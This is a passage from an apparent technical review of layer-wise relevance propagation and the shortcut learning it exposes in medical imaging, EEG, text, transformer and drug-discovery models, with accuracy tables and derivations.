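The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $R_v$ is the relevance of voxel $v$ (a three-dimensional pixel), and $M_v$ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Because the total relevance is fixed, rewarding relevance inside the brain also reduces it outside.

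The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people that the network classified correctly. The rows differ in how the software aligned each scan with a standard brain. Linear alignment moves the scan as a whole, while nonlinear alignment also warps it locally.

| Alignment | Whole head | Skull removed | Whole head, relevance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
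| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

A simple statistical model using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the fluid-filled ventricles reached 82.0 per cent, about the same as the best conventional network. This supports the idea that the conventional networks mainly measured volume.

After guided training, the relevance was mostly in deep tissue next to the ventricles. Its location inside the brain is not independent confirmation, because the training rewarded relevance there and Tinauer and colleagues kept only guided models with at least 90 per cent of their relevance inside the brain. The higher accuracy is better evidence, but all the scans came from one scanner. There was also no separate test set, so the researchers report results on the same held-out scans they used to choose among models.

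Their later paper, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), tests skull stripping more directly. It uses 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people, matched for age and sex, from ADNI, a large collection from many hospitals. Besides the original scans, it uses black-and-white versions in which every voxel above a brightness threshold is white and all others are black. This removes the tissue's shading and keeps only shapes. With the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan shows little more than the outline of the brain. Higher thresholds also reveal the ventricles and then the hippocampus, a region that shrinks early in the disease.

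They trained up to 30 networks for each version and also tested them on Austrian scans from two local studies.

| Scan | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, original | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, low threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Whole head, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Whole head, high threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Skull removed, original | 81.6% | 72.9% |
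| Skull removed, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Skull removed, high threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

On ADNI, skull stripping raised accuracy from 71 to 82 per cent, and removing all shading from the stripped scans lowered it by at most 3.5 percentage points. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and on the contour that skull stripping creates, and they call this a Clever Hans effect.

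Whether it deserves that name is debatable. The edge is an artifact, but the volume inside it is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease that doctors also use. The researchers acknowledge this, but they are concerned that networks may neglect more specific changes in the tissue. A more practical concern is that the edge's reliability depends on the software that draws it.

The Austrian scans support this second concern. On them, the network for skull-stripped scans lost its entire advantage, while the network for whole heads did as well as before. Skull stripping had also introduced a systematic difference in brain volume between the two collections, which could mislead a network that had learned typical volumes from ADNI. But this cannot explain everything, because accuracy also fell from 73 to 52 per cent on the middle-threshold whole-head scans, which had similar volumes in both collections.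 The skull-stripped network still did not perform measurably worse than the whole-head network on the Austrian scans.

Without the Austrian test, the same gain can look like a pure improvement. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that skull stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent, and attributes this to the removal of irrelevant features and noise. But a shortcut could also raise accuracy on the original collection, so the gain does not show which explanation is correct.

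### Do the heatmaps only mark what stands out?

In a skull-stripped scan, the edge between the black background and the brain tissue is one of the strongest. In the watermark experiment, LRP-αβ gave high relevance to visible lettering even when the networks had not learned to use it, so it might also highlight the brain's outline whether or not the network uses it. Tinauer and colleagues could have tested this by computing heatmaps for a network trained to predict something unrelated to brain volume, but they did not.

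Heatmaps for the original skull-stripped scans had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the black-and-white stripped scans, but only 0.13 with those for whole heads. Part of the similarity between heatmaps for stripped scans arises because LRP-αβ gives no relevance to voxels with the value zero, so these heatmaps all have the same blank background.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence because they do not depend on heatmaps. With the low threshold, removing the skull raised accuracy on ADNI from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent, even though the stripped scans contained little besides the outline. A network can therefore reach most of this accuracy from the outline. This does not prove that a network trained on the full scans uses the outline, because each version of the scans had its own network. A direct test would be to shift the outline slightly in the scans, or smooth out the tissue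 inside it, and measure how a single trained network's predictions change.

Relevance on a lesion is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the disease. Many lesions are brighter or darker than the tissue around them, and this salience might produce relevance there even if the network mainly used a scanner mark. Relevance on the colourful plasters in photographs of skin lesions might also reflect their salience, although changing the network's internal signal for plasters did change its predictions.

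Tinauer's group later used R2* maps, which measure a physical property of tissue related to its iron content and so avoid arbitrary units of brightness (Tinauer, 2025, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*). Grouping the heatmaps with SpRAy's spectral clustering showed that the networks' strategies differed depending on preprocessing and training, even where accuracy was similar. This suggests that quantitative maps do not remove the influence of preprocessing. The relevance-guided network separated patients from healthy people most clearly.

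### Chest X-rays and models trained without labels

Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large model that others have trained on a broad collection of data. This training usually needs no diagnostic labels. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying texts, and PubMedCLIP is a version of it that was trained further on medical images and captions. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from it. If the representation emphasises a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on that shortcut too.

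Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, looked for this problem in the representation itself. A representation has no "horse" or "disease" score that LRP could divide, so they explained the similarity between two images instead. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is

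$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x') .$$

Ordinary LRP can divide each $\Phi_k(x)$ among the pixels of its image. Let $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ be the share of pixel $i$. Replacing both factors by their sums of shares and multiplying out gives

$$y = \sum_{i,i'} \left( \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\, R_{i'}^{(k)}(x') \right),$$

provided that LRP conserves the scores. The expression in brackets is the relevance of a pair of pixels, one from each image. This method is called BiLRP.

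Suppose each X-ray has just two inputs, lung and lettering, both equal to 1. The representation consists of $\Phi_1 = \text{lung} + 3 \times \text{lettering} = 4$ and $\Phi_2 = \text{lung} = 1$. The similarity of two such images is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17, which BiLRP divides as follows:

| | Lung in second image | Lettering in second image |
|---|---|---|
| Lung in first image | 2 | 3 |
| Lettering in first image | 3 | 9 |

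More than half of the similarity comes from lettering in both images. Real images need far larger tables. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues sum the relevance over patches and draw lines only between the most relevant pairs.

The chest X-rays used to test PubMedCLIP came from two sources. The US National Institutes of Health supplied 2,597 images from before the pandemic, all without COVID-19. A GitHub collection supplied 342 images with the disease and 193 without. For pairs of COVID-19 images, BiLRP attributed the similarity to text-like annotations on both images, not to the lungs.

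The danger of merging collections in this way was already known, and Kauffmann and colleagues deliberately modeled their setup on the one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). But PubMedCLIP's reliance on annotations was a new finding, and BiLRP could show it without using the diagnoses or the source of each image.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the representation, and its errors differed sharply between the two sources. The false positive rate is the share of images without COVID-19 that the classifier labels as having it.

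| Test images | Number without COVID-19 | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 14% | 88.6% |
| GitHub | 25 | 40% | 75.2% |
| NIH | 45 | 0% | 100% |

The accuracy for all images and for GitHub is balanced between the two classes, while the NIH test images are all negative. The 40 per cent error rate is ten errors, and with only 25 images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. Even so, the difference from NIH is unlikely to be due to chance.

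The overall figure of 88.6 per cent means little, because a classifier could reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1 per cent by recognising only the source of each image. If it labelled every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, it would get all 70 positive cases and 45 of the 70 negative ones right. The actual classifier did somewhat better, so it must have used more than the source.

Ordinary LRP heatmaps of the classifier suggest how the errors arose. The classifier used annotations in positive images as evidence for COVID-19, and marks in the upper right corner of negative images as evidence against it. Most negative training images came from NIH, and their marks differ from those on the negative GitHub images. Those negative GitHub images therefore lacked the usual evidence against the disease, and the classifier often labelled them positive.

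This account fits the error rates, but the researchers did not test it by erasing the annotations from the X-rays and measuring the errors again. The negative GitHub images may also be harder to classify for medical reasons, for example if some show other lung diseases. Because lettering is bright and sharp-edged, the salience objection applies to these heatmaps too.

A test on ordinary photographs makes the explanation more credible. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on several foundation models. BiLRP indicated that CLIP compared garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models trained without text, relied on the truck itself. Adding a logo to every test image lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. With the other two models, and with a network trained on labels, accuracy fell by at most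 0.6 points. The logo was equally visible to all the models, so the difference comes from what they had learned.

*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by BIFOLD, the institute of several of the researchers, states that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. This is plausible because reading text in a picture helps match it with its caption. If so, the problem may not come only from the X-ray collection. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, the truck classifier's accuracy on images with logos rose to 85.0 per cent. They did not report the same correction for the X-ray classifier.

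In a test with 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models trained without text, relied on the people holding the fish. When all the test images contained people and the classes were balanced, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent with SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent with BarlowTwins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this partly to training, in which the models learn to match different crops of the same photograph and can often do so using only a person in the middle.

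Preprocessing also affected a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each picture with pictures of faultless products. The detector missed 4 per cent of the defects in its original test, but LRP showed that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a better method, which smooths such detail, it missed 26 per cent. A test on images prepared in the original way would not have revealed this problem. Blurring the input before the comparison restored most of the performance.

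### Eye movements in recordings of the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages from the brain with electrodes on the scalp, which also pick up signals from the eyes, muscles and heart. A model can mistake these signals for brain activity. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied a version of LRP for transformers to LaBraM, a model pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG.

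In the main test, people saw a target on the left or right of a screen and clenched the fist on that side, or imagined doing so. The model had to determine the side from four seconds of recording at 64 electrodes. It was tested on people who were not in the training data. Across five training runs, the fine-tuned model's balanced accuracy averaged 62.5 per cent. Two runs exceeded 70 per cent, and the other three were close to chance. Versions trained from scratch, or with the pretrained weights frozen, also did little better than chance.

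In the runs where the model generalised poorly, the heatmaps showed high relevance at electrodes near the eyes. In the successful runs, relevance was stronger on one side of the head, towards the temples. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful models relied on eye movements, because people tend to look at the target. They found this pattern through the heatmaps and had not planted it, although eye signals are a familiar problem in EEG research.

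This explanation does not fully explain the test results. The people in the test data saw the same targets, so their eye movements should also have predicted the side, and a model that had learned a reliable eye signal should have done better than guessing. Perhaps the signals varied too much between people, or perhaps the models had memorised noise and the eye electrodes stood out because blinks and eye movements produce large voltages.

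A test with heartbeats counts against salience as the only explanation. The researchers trained the model to detect heartbeats in EEG from people using virtual reality. The heart's signal is strongest at the electrodes closest to it, and in every run the relevance was concentrated at Iz, low on the back of the head. If LRP simply marked large voltages, the eye electrodes should have stood out too. However, this model had learned its task, with a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent, and heatmaps may be less informative for models that have learned little.

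The sign of the relevance was also unstable. Different runs produced similar patterns, but an electrode with positive relevance in one run could have negative relevance in another, even though the task and labels were the same. This happened in the heartbeat test too. The researchers therefore interpreted the absolute size of the relevance, which indicates which electrodes mattered but not whether a signal counted as evidence for left or right.

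One possible cause is the way they combined the heatmaps. The model has a single output, positive for one side and negative for the other, and they added up the relevance over all recordings. Evidence for the two sides then largely cancels out, and the sign of the remainder may depend on which answer the model slightly favours after that training run. Separate heatmaps for each side would test this. Some of the variation may also be real, because models can learn different strategies in different training runs. Bykov and colleagues found variation even within one network trained on pictures of clothes. When they left dropout on, its gradient heatmaps for a single picture of trousers fell into seven groups.

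The individual heatmaps of the best run passed an intervention test. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues replaced the signals of ten electrodes, one after another, with an average signal. The output changed about 15 times as much when they started with the electrodes that LRP ranked highest as when they chose electrodes at random, and more than twice as much as when they ranked them by gradient times input. They did not run this test on the unsuccessful models, which they suspect of using eye movements.

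Even the successful models may not have used signals from the hand area of the brain. The electrodes with the most relevance were closer to regions that control the eyes and face. The researchers then trained 20 new models on all the electrodes, 20 on ten electrodes around those regions, and 20 on the rest. Average balanced accuracy was 66.4 per cent with all the electrodes, 63.5 per cent with only the ten, and 58.4 per cent with the rest.

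The ten electrodes therefore carry much of the useful information, but its source is unclear. They include C5 and C6, which are next to the electrodes commonly used to measure hand movements, so removing the ten may also remove some of the intended signal. They do not include the electrodes directly above the eyes, which the models that did worst could still use. A new recording with the target always in the middle of the screen, and an arrow or word to indicate the hand, would separate the two explanations better.

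## Text classifiers, from word counts to recurrent networks and transformers

A reader can check a heatmap of a text by reading the words that carry the relevance. Deleting or replacing a word is also much easier than cleanly removing a watermark from an image. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied LRP to two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts by topic. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, but one relied partly on people's names.

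### Two ways to represent words

The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages to twenty internet discussion groups such as sci.space and sci.med. Arras and colleagues trained on 11,314 posts and tested on 7,532 from a different period. They removed the headers, which contain the sender's name and the subject line.

One classifier is a support vector machine, here a linear model of word counts. It has one input for each of 70,631 words and ignores their order. If a word occurs $n$ times in a post, its input is

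$$x = n \left( 1 + \log \frac{1+N}{1+N_w} \right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training posts and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. The researchers then rescale the inputs of each post to a common length. With natural logarithms, the factor in brackets is 1 for a word that occurs in every post and 8 for a word that occurs in only nine. LRP multiplies each input by its weight, so a rare word starts with an advantage, much as a bright pixel does in a photograph.

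The other classifier is a convolutional network. It represents each word by 300 numbers, which an earlier model learned from other text, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The network's 800 filters slide over the post two words at a time, and only each filter's highest value counts towards the topic. LRP passes a filter's relevance back to the two words that produced that value, then adds up the relevance of each word's 300 numbers to get the word's relevance.

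The word-count classifier was 80.10 per cent accurate and the network 80.19 per cent, a difference of about seven posts. Networks whose filters covered one or three words scored slightly lower, at 79.79 and 79.75 per cent.

### Names as clues to the topic

To find out which words each classifier relied on, Arras and colleagues ran LRP for one topic at a time over all the test posts and listed the twenty words with the highest relevance. The network's lists consisted of words related to the topic. Some of these words did not occur in the training posts, but the numbers representing them were similar to those representing words that did.

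The word-count classifier's list for sci.space included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training posts, 54.1 per cent of the occurrences of "pat" and 79.1 per cent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in sci.space. All nine posts containing "nicho" were in that group. The words probably refer to regular contributors, whose names remained in signatures and quoted messages after the headers were removed.

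A name identifies the people in a discussion, not its topic, so it is a shortcut. It works on the test posts as long as the same people keep writing to the same group, but it would fail on a collection with other contributors, or if Henry wrote to sci.med.

Unlike the horse photographs, this case comes with a count of how well the feature predicts the label. Arras and colleagues did not delete the names and classify the posts again, but this matters less for a linear model, because deleting "henry" lowers the sci.space score by the word's own contribution, apart from the effect of rescaling the post. They also did not report how many posts the classifier would get wrong without the names.

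LRP revealed the names, but the classifier is linear, so a list of its largest weights might have revealed them too.

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is less affected by such regularities in the word counts. This may be partly because words outside its vocabulary entered the network as 300 zeros, which made all unknown surnames identical. That would keep the network from relying on some names, but not through any better representation of the topic.

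Convolutional networks can learn names too. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained one on the same collection without removing all the headers. In a sci.electronics post, LRP marked the sender's surname, "Kolstad", as evidence for the topic. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in sci.electronics. A person who had marked the important words in the post did not mark the name.

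Poerner and colleagues use this example to argue that human judgement is a poor way to evaluate explanations, because a good explanation should show what the model uses. They are probably right that the network had learned the name, but they did not check by deleting it.

### Deleting the most relevant words

Arras and colleagues tested whether relevance in general matches how their networks behave. They took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the numbers that represent those words to zero. They chose the words by LRP, by sensitivity analysis (the squared gradient) or at random.

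On posts that the networks had classified correctly, deleting the words with the most relevance for the correct topic reduced accuracy fastest when LRP was used to rank the words. On misclassified posts, deleting the words with the most negative relevance for the correct topic raised accuracy most with LRP. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion in the second test. Its values are never negative, so the lowest ones mark words that make no difference rather than words that count against the topic.

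The two methods often agreed on the most relevant word. For one network, the top word was the same in 81.9 per cent of 1,165 posts, but the top four words were the same in only 4 per cent.

The deletion test is good evidence that the heatmaps reflect what the networks respond to. But it does little to reveal shortcuts, because deleting a name the network relies on would lower accuracy just as deleting "orbit" would. The researchers also ran the test only on the networks, not on the classifier with the suspicious names.

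They also argued for the network by condensing each post into a list of numbers, weighted by relevance, and testing how well a simple classifier could sort these summaries by topic. Its accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the network's relevance scores and 79.8 per cent with those of the word-count classifier. They interpret this difference as greater explanatory power. But the measure rewards relevance on any word that predicts the topic, including "henry", so a high score does not distinguish a sound explanation from one that exposes a shortcut.

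### Passing relevance through a gate

A recurrent network applies the same layer to each word in turn. LRP works on the unrolled network, a chain with one copy of the layer per word. It starts from the score, after the last word, and sends relevance back along the chain. At each copy, it assigns some of the relevance to that copy's word and passes the rest to the previous copy.

The difficulty is multiplication. The common LSTM (long short-term memory) network updates each entry of its memory by

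$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t ,$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the old memory and $g_t$ is the new signal. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each to keep. The basic rule divides relevance among terms in a sum, but not between two factors of a product.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed that when a gate multiplies a signal, the signal should receive all the relevance and the gate none. Suppose the old memory is 1.2 and the forget gate is 0.5, so the network keeps 0.6. The new signal is 0.5 and the input gate is 0.8, which adds 0.4 and brings the new memory to 1. If the new memory's relevance is 2, the basic rule assigns 1.2 to the first product and 0.8 to the second. The old memory receives all of the 1.2, which then goes back towards earlier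 words, and the new signal receives the 0.8. That signal came from a weighted sum of the current word and the network's previous output. If the word contributed three quarters of the sum, it receives 0.6 and the previous output receives 0.2.

The gates still affect the result. With an input gate of 0.1, the new signal would add only 0.05 to the memory and get a relevance of about 0.15. Samek and colleagues also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition, using a reference point at which the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged.

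Other researchers have proposed splitting the relevance between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. The proportional rule is unstable when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.5, the rule divides each value by their sum, 0.3, so the gate gets 2.7 times the product's relevance and the signal gets −1.7 times.

However, giving the gate no relevance can hide some of a word's influence. The network computes each gate from the words, so a word can affect the score by opening or closing a gate for its neighbours, but it gets no relevance for doing so. A gendered word that worked mainly in this way could change a prediction and hardly appear in the heatmap.

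### Film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM network that reads sentences from film reviews in both directions and sorts them into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network classified 46.3 per cent of sentences correctly, or 82.9 per cent when the only classes were positive and negative. On 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, choosing which words to delete by their LRP relevance again changed the accuracy more than choosing them by sensitivity analysis or at random.

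The ten words with the most relevance for "very positive" were mostly expected ones, such as "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent". But they also included "screen" and "wall", which do not express approval. Sensitivity analysis ranked "wall" highly too. The paper presents the list as a success and does not examine these two words. They could have ranked highly because of a few enthusiastic reviews in a small data set, and someone looking for shortcuts should check this possibility.

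*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) later used the same network to examine combinations of words. In 213 phrases such as "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for that class and the positive word had −1.4. The network had therefore learned something about negation as well as which words are positive.

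The network had not learned to handle negation reliably. It classified "ecks this one off your must-see list" as very positive, and the heatmap marked "must-see" as strong evidence for that class. The researchers then tested the network on short sentences they wrote themselves. It recognised the negation in "neither a must-see film", but still classified "never a must-see film" as very positive. This intervention test confirmed the weakness suggested by the heatmap, although on only a few sentences. The weakness concerns grammar, and the researchers did not test whether it comes from a peculiarity of the training reviews.

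### Arithmetic with a known answer

Real sentences have no agreed correct heatmap, so Arras and colleagues also trained tiny LSTM networks to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. All the relevance should fall on those two numbers. The first two columns below give the percentage of relevance that fell there, averaged over 50 networks for each task. The last column comes from deleting up to three words from correctly classified film reviews, most relevant first. It is scaled so that deleting random words scores 0 and choosing words by how much their removal changes the predicted probability scores 100.

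| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Deletion in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 99.95 | 99.3 | 97 |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15 |
| LRP, equal halves | 54.1 | 42.3 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 66 |
| Occlusion | 99.8 | 25.4 | 96 |

Applying the proportional rule to the gates would make an LRP heatmap close to useless here, even though that rule also conserves relevance.

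Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion, which removes one input at a time, fails at subtraction because the networks were always given two numbers in training and don't handle a missing one well. Intervention tests that delete a word can have a similar problem, since the remaining sentence may be unlike any in the training data. Replacing the word with another suitable one, as with "neither" and "never", avoids much of this problem.

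### Stitched documents and verb endings

Poerner and colleagues built a test that needs neither deletion nor human judgement. They shuffled the sentences of all the test documents, joined them ten at a time, and had a network classify each resulting document. If the network classifies a document as "sci.space", the word with the most relevance should come from a sci.space post.

For five kinds of network, this was true of LRP in 79 to 89 per cent of the stitched newsgroup posts, against about 20 per cent for a word chosen at random. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, which had only two classes, LRP scored 84 to 92 per cent and random choice 66 to 70 per cent. The researchers' own method, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on short excerpts, did as well as LRP or slightly better on the newsgroup posts.

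They acknowledge that the expected answer is imperfect, since a positive review can contain a negative sentence. A more serious limitation for studying bias is that a network relying entirely on names could get a perfect score, because "Henry" in a sentence from sci.space counts as a hit. The test shows whether LRP finds the text the network used, but not whether that text is a sound basis for the classification.

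In another of their tests, a network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the answer depends on "children", not on the closer noun "telescope". When the networks were right, LRP gave the subject the most relevance in 86 to 91 per cent of sentences. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have scored about 66 per cent. The method based on short excerpts reached only 62 to 67 per cent, because an excerpt often leaves out the subject or the end of the sentence.

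Poerner and colleagues also looked at the networks' mistakes. If a network wrongly predicts "is" after "the children with the telescope", one would expect LRP to assign high relevance to "telescope". In 52 to 63 per cent of the mistakes, LRP gave the most relevance to a noun that matched the wrong prediction, compared with 12 or 13 per cent for random choice. LRP therefore often identifies a plausible reason for an error, but in a large minority of cases it gives the most relevance to some other word.

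### Attention and normalisation layers

Transformers update the numbers that represent each word by taking a weighted average over all the words,

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i ,$$

where the network computes the attention weights $p_{ij}$ from the words themselves. An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP to rank attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights. It stopped at the layer of interest and did not continue to the words.

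In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) explain why multiplying inputs by gradients distributes relevance incorrectly. Each word affects an attention head's weighted average both through its own vector and through the attention weights. The gradient includes both effects, and the resulting scores generally do not add up to the relevance passed down from the layer above, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

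Normalisation layers cause a more drastic loss. They subtract the mean of a list of numbers and divide by the standard deviation, so (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). Doubling the input to (2, 6) gives (−1, 1) again. Since multiplying all the inputs by a constant does not change the output, the products of input and gradient add up to zero. In practice the layer adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, and the share of relevance that survives is

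$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} .$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, that is one part in 100,000.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor as constants while computing the heatmap. Both layers then become weighted sums, so the basic rule applies, with $p_{ij}$ as the weights in the attention step.

Ali and colleagues report that this did better than existing methods on most of their tests, in which they added or removed inputs in order of relevance. But it has the same limitation as the rule for gates, since a word that changes the prediction only by directing attention to other words gets no relevance.

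*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also notes that early versions, including this one, had no special rule for the activation functions in the layers between the attention steps. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues presented in 2024, modifies the gradient at activation functions as well as at attention and normalisation layers. It then multiplies the result by the input, so computing a heatmap takes only one backward pass.

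Researchers are still revising these rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers also needs to assign relevance to each word's position, which the network receives along with the word. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the basic operations that software records when it runs a model, so that each new design does not need its own version of LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the effect of removing one input at a time. Some disagreement is expected, since the two measures already differ in a network with two inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP outside language, using average absolute relevance to judge which inputs a forecasting model depends on.

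### Plausible words and evidence of bias

These papers are mainly about computing better heatmaps. Ali and colleagues mention recruitment as a reason to explain transformers, because explanations could help verify that a model does not discriminate against protected groups. But the data they list for their experiments are reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules.

In the text studies above, the clearest shortcut LRP found was the use of names in newsgroup posts. Most of the other examples show a model using sensible words, but this does not rule out bias, because a short list of the most relevant words can easily miss a common word that shifts every prediction slightly.

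The newsgroup study might have led to a finding about gender. In the word-count classifier, "she" was the twentieth most relevant word for sci.med, which Arras and colleagues attribute to a single post that uses the word 18 times. The repetition explains why the relevance was so large, but not why it was positive. Inputs to this model are never negative, so "she" almost certainly had a positive weight, and the classifier treated it as evidence for medicine. Swapping "she" and "he" in the test posts would show how much this affects the classifier's predictions.

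Gamboa and Lee (2024) found sexist and homophobic bias in multilingual language models with a different method, a score based on information theory that measures how much each word contributes. Testing whether a heatmap can reveal such bias requires texts in which the words that should matter are known. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) created such a collection for gender in *GECOBench*.

One dataset contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's summaries of classic books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a harder version of the data, only the words for the subject of the sentence change, so the aunt remains an aunt. A model has to identify the gender from the sentence. The three versions differ only in the altered words, so a word such as "kitchen" cannot help to tell them apart.

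The benchmark measures the share of relevance on the altered words,

$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_j s_j h_j ,$$

where $s_j$ is the relevance of word $j$, rescaled so that no value is negative and the total is 1, and $h_j$ is 1 for an altered word and 0 for any other. If all seven words in the example about the aunt had equal relevance and only "she" and "her" counted, the score would be 2/7, or about 0.29.

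Wilming and colleagues tested eight feature attribution methods, not including LRP, on versions of BERT, a widely used transformer. Most methods scored below 0.25 when only the subject's words changed, and they often did better when all the gendered words changed. Integrated Gradients was consistently the best of the eight, but it scored lower than a simple calculation, made without the model, of how each word varies with the label.

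Despite these low scores, the models were not guessing. On the data in which all gendered words were changed, all versions of BERT with further training were at least 98.7 per cent accurate, which they could achieve only by using those words. Relevance on "kitchen" could still reflect a stereotype from BERT's original training that raises the "female" score of all three versions without changing the answer. The word could also be a suppressor, or the method could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that developers would find it hard to tell such causes apart. Replacing "kitchen" with "room" would at least show whether the model responds to the word.

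Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the problem to gender bias in BERT's embeddings, the numbers that first represent each word. The explanations improved when they retrained or adjusted the embeddings on their balanced sentences but left the attention layers alone. Better classification is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy was already very high without this step. But when they adjusted the attention layers too, the explanations were worse again on the data with all gendered words changed, which bias in the embeddings alone does not explain.

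They also trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch, using no biased text. Almost all the methods did much better on it, and multiplying inputs by gradients became the best of the eight. This fits their explanation, but the network was also far simpler than BERT. Ali and colleagues had shown that multiplying inputs by gradients loses relevance in BERT's normalisation layers for reasons unrelated to gender. A full-sized BERT trained only on gender-balanced text would be a better control.

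## Drug discovery models for binding, toxicity and drug targets

Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Drug discovery models predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, whether it is toxic, or how well it dissolves in water, and chemists use the predictions to decide which molecules to make and test. Researchers have found serious shortcuts in these models, mostly by removing the protein from the input and seeing that the predictions stayed almost as good. LRP has contributed little to finding these shortcuts. The studies that used it mainly reported relevance on atoms that a chemist would expect to matter.

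### What the models predict

Chemists call a molecule that binds to a protein a ligand, and the protein that a drug should act on its target. They usually measure binding strength by the dissociation constant $K_d$, the concentration of free ligand at which half of the protein's binding sites are full. Stronger binding means a lower constant. Models typically predict

$$\mathrm{p}K = -\log_{10} K_d ,$$

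with $K_d$ in moles per litre. A $K_d$ of one micromole per litre gives a pK of 6, and a thousand times less gives 9. An error of 1 in pK is therefore an error by a factor of ten.

Virtual screening is a simpler task, in which a model only has to separate molecules that bind to a target (actives) from those that do not. Laboratories publish far more actives than non-binders, so dataset builders add decoys, which are molecules with physical properties similar to those of the actives but different structures. The builders assume that decoys do not bind.

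In both tasks, the answer depends on how the ligand and the protein fit together. But a model can score well without learning anything about the fit if the ligands alone are enough to predict the answer.

### Screening molecules without the protein

In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) tested this on DUD-E, a standard virtual screening collection with 102 target proteins, 22,886 active compounds and more than a million decoys. For each target, they trained one convolutional network on three-dimensional grids of the ligand in the protein's pocket, and another on grids in which a single dummy atom replaced the protein.

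Both kinds of network had an average AUROC of 0.98. For the networks trained with the protein, Chen and colleagues then replaced the protein with the dummy atom only in the test. This intervention changed the AUROC by an average of 0.0006 across all 102 targets, which shows that the networks made almost no use of the protein.

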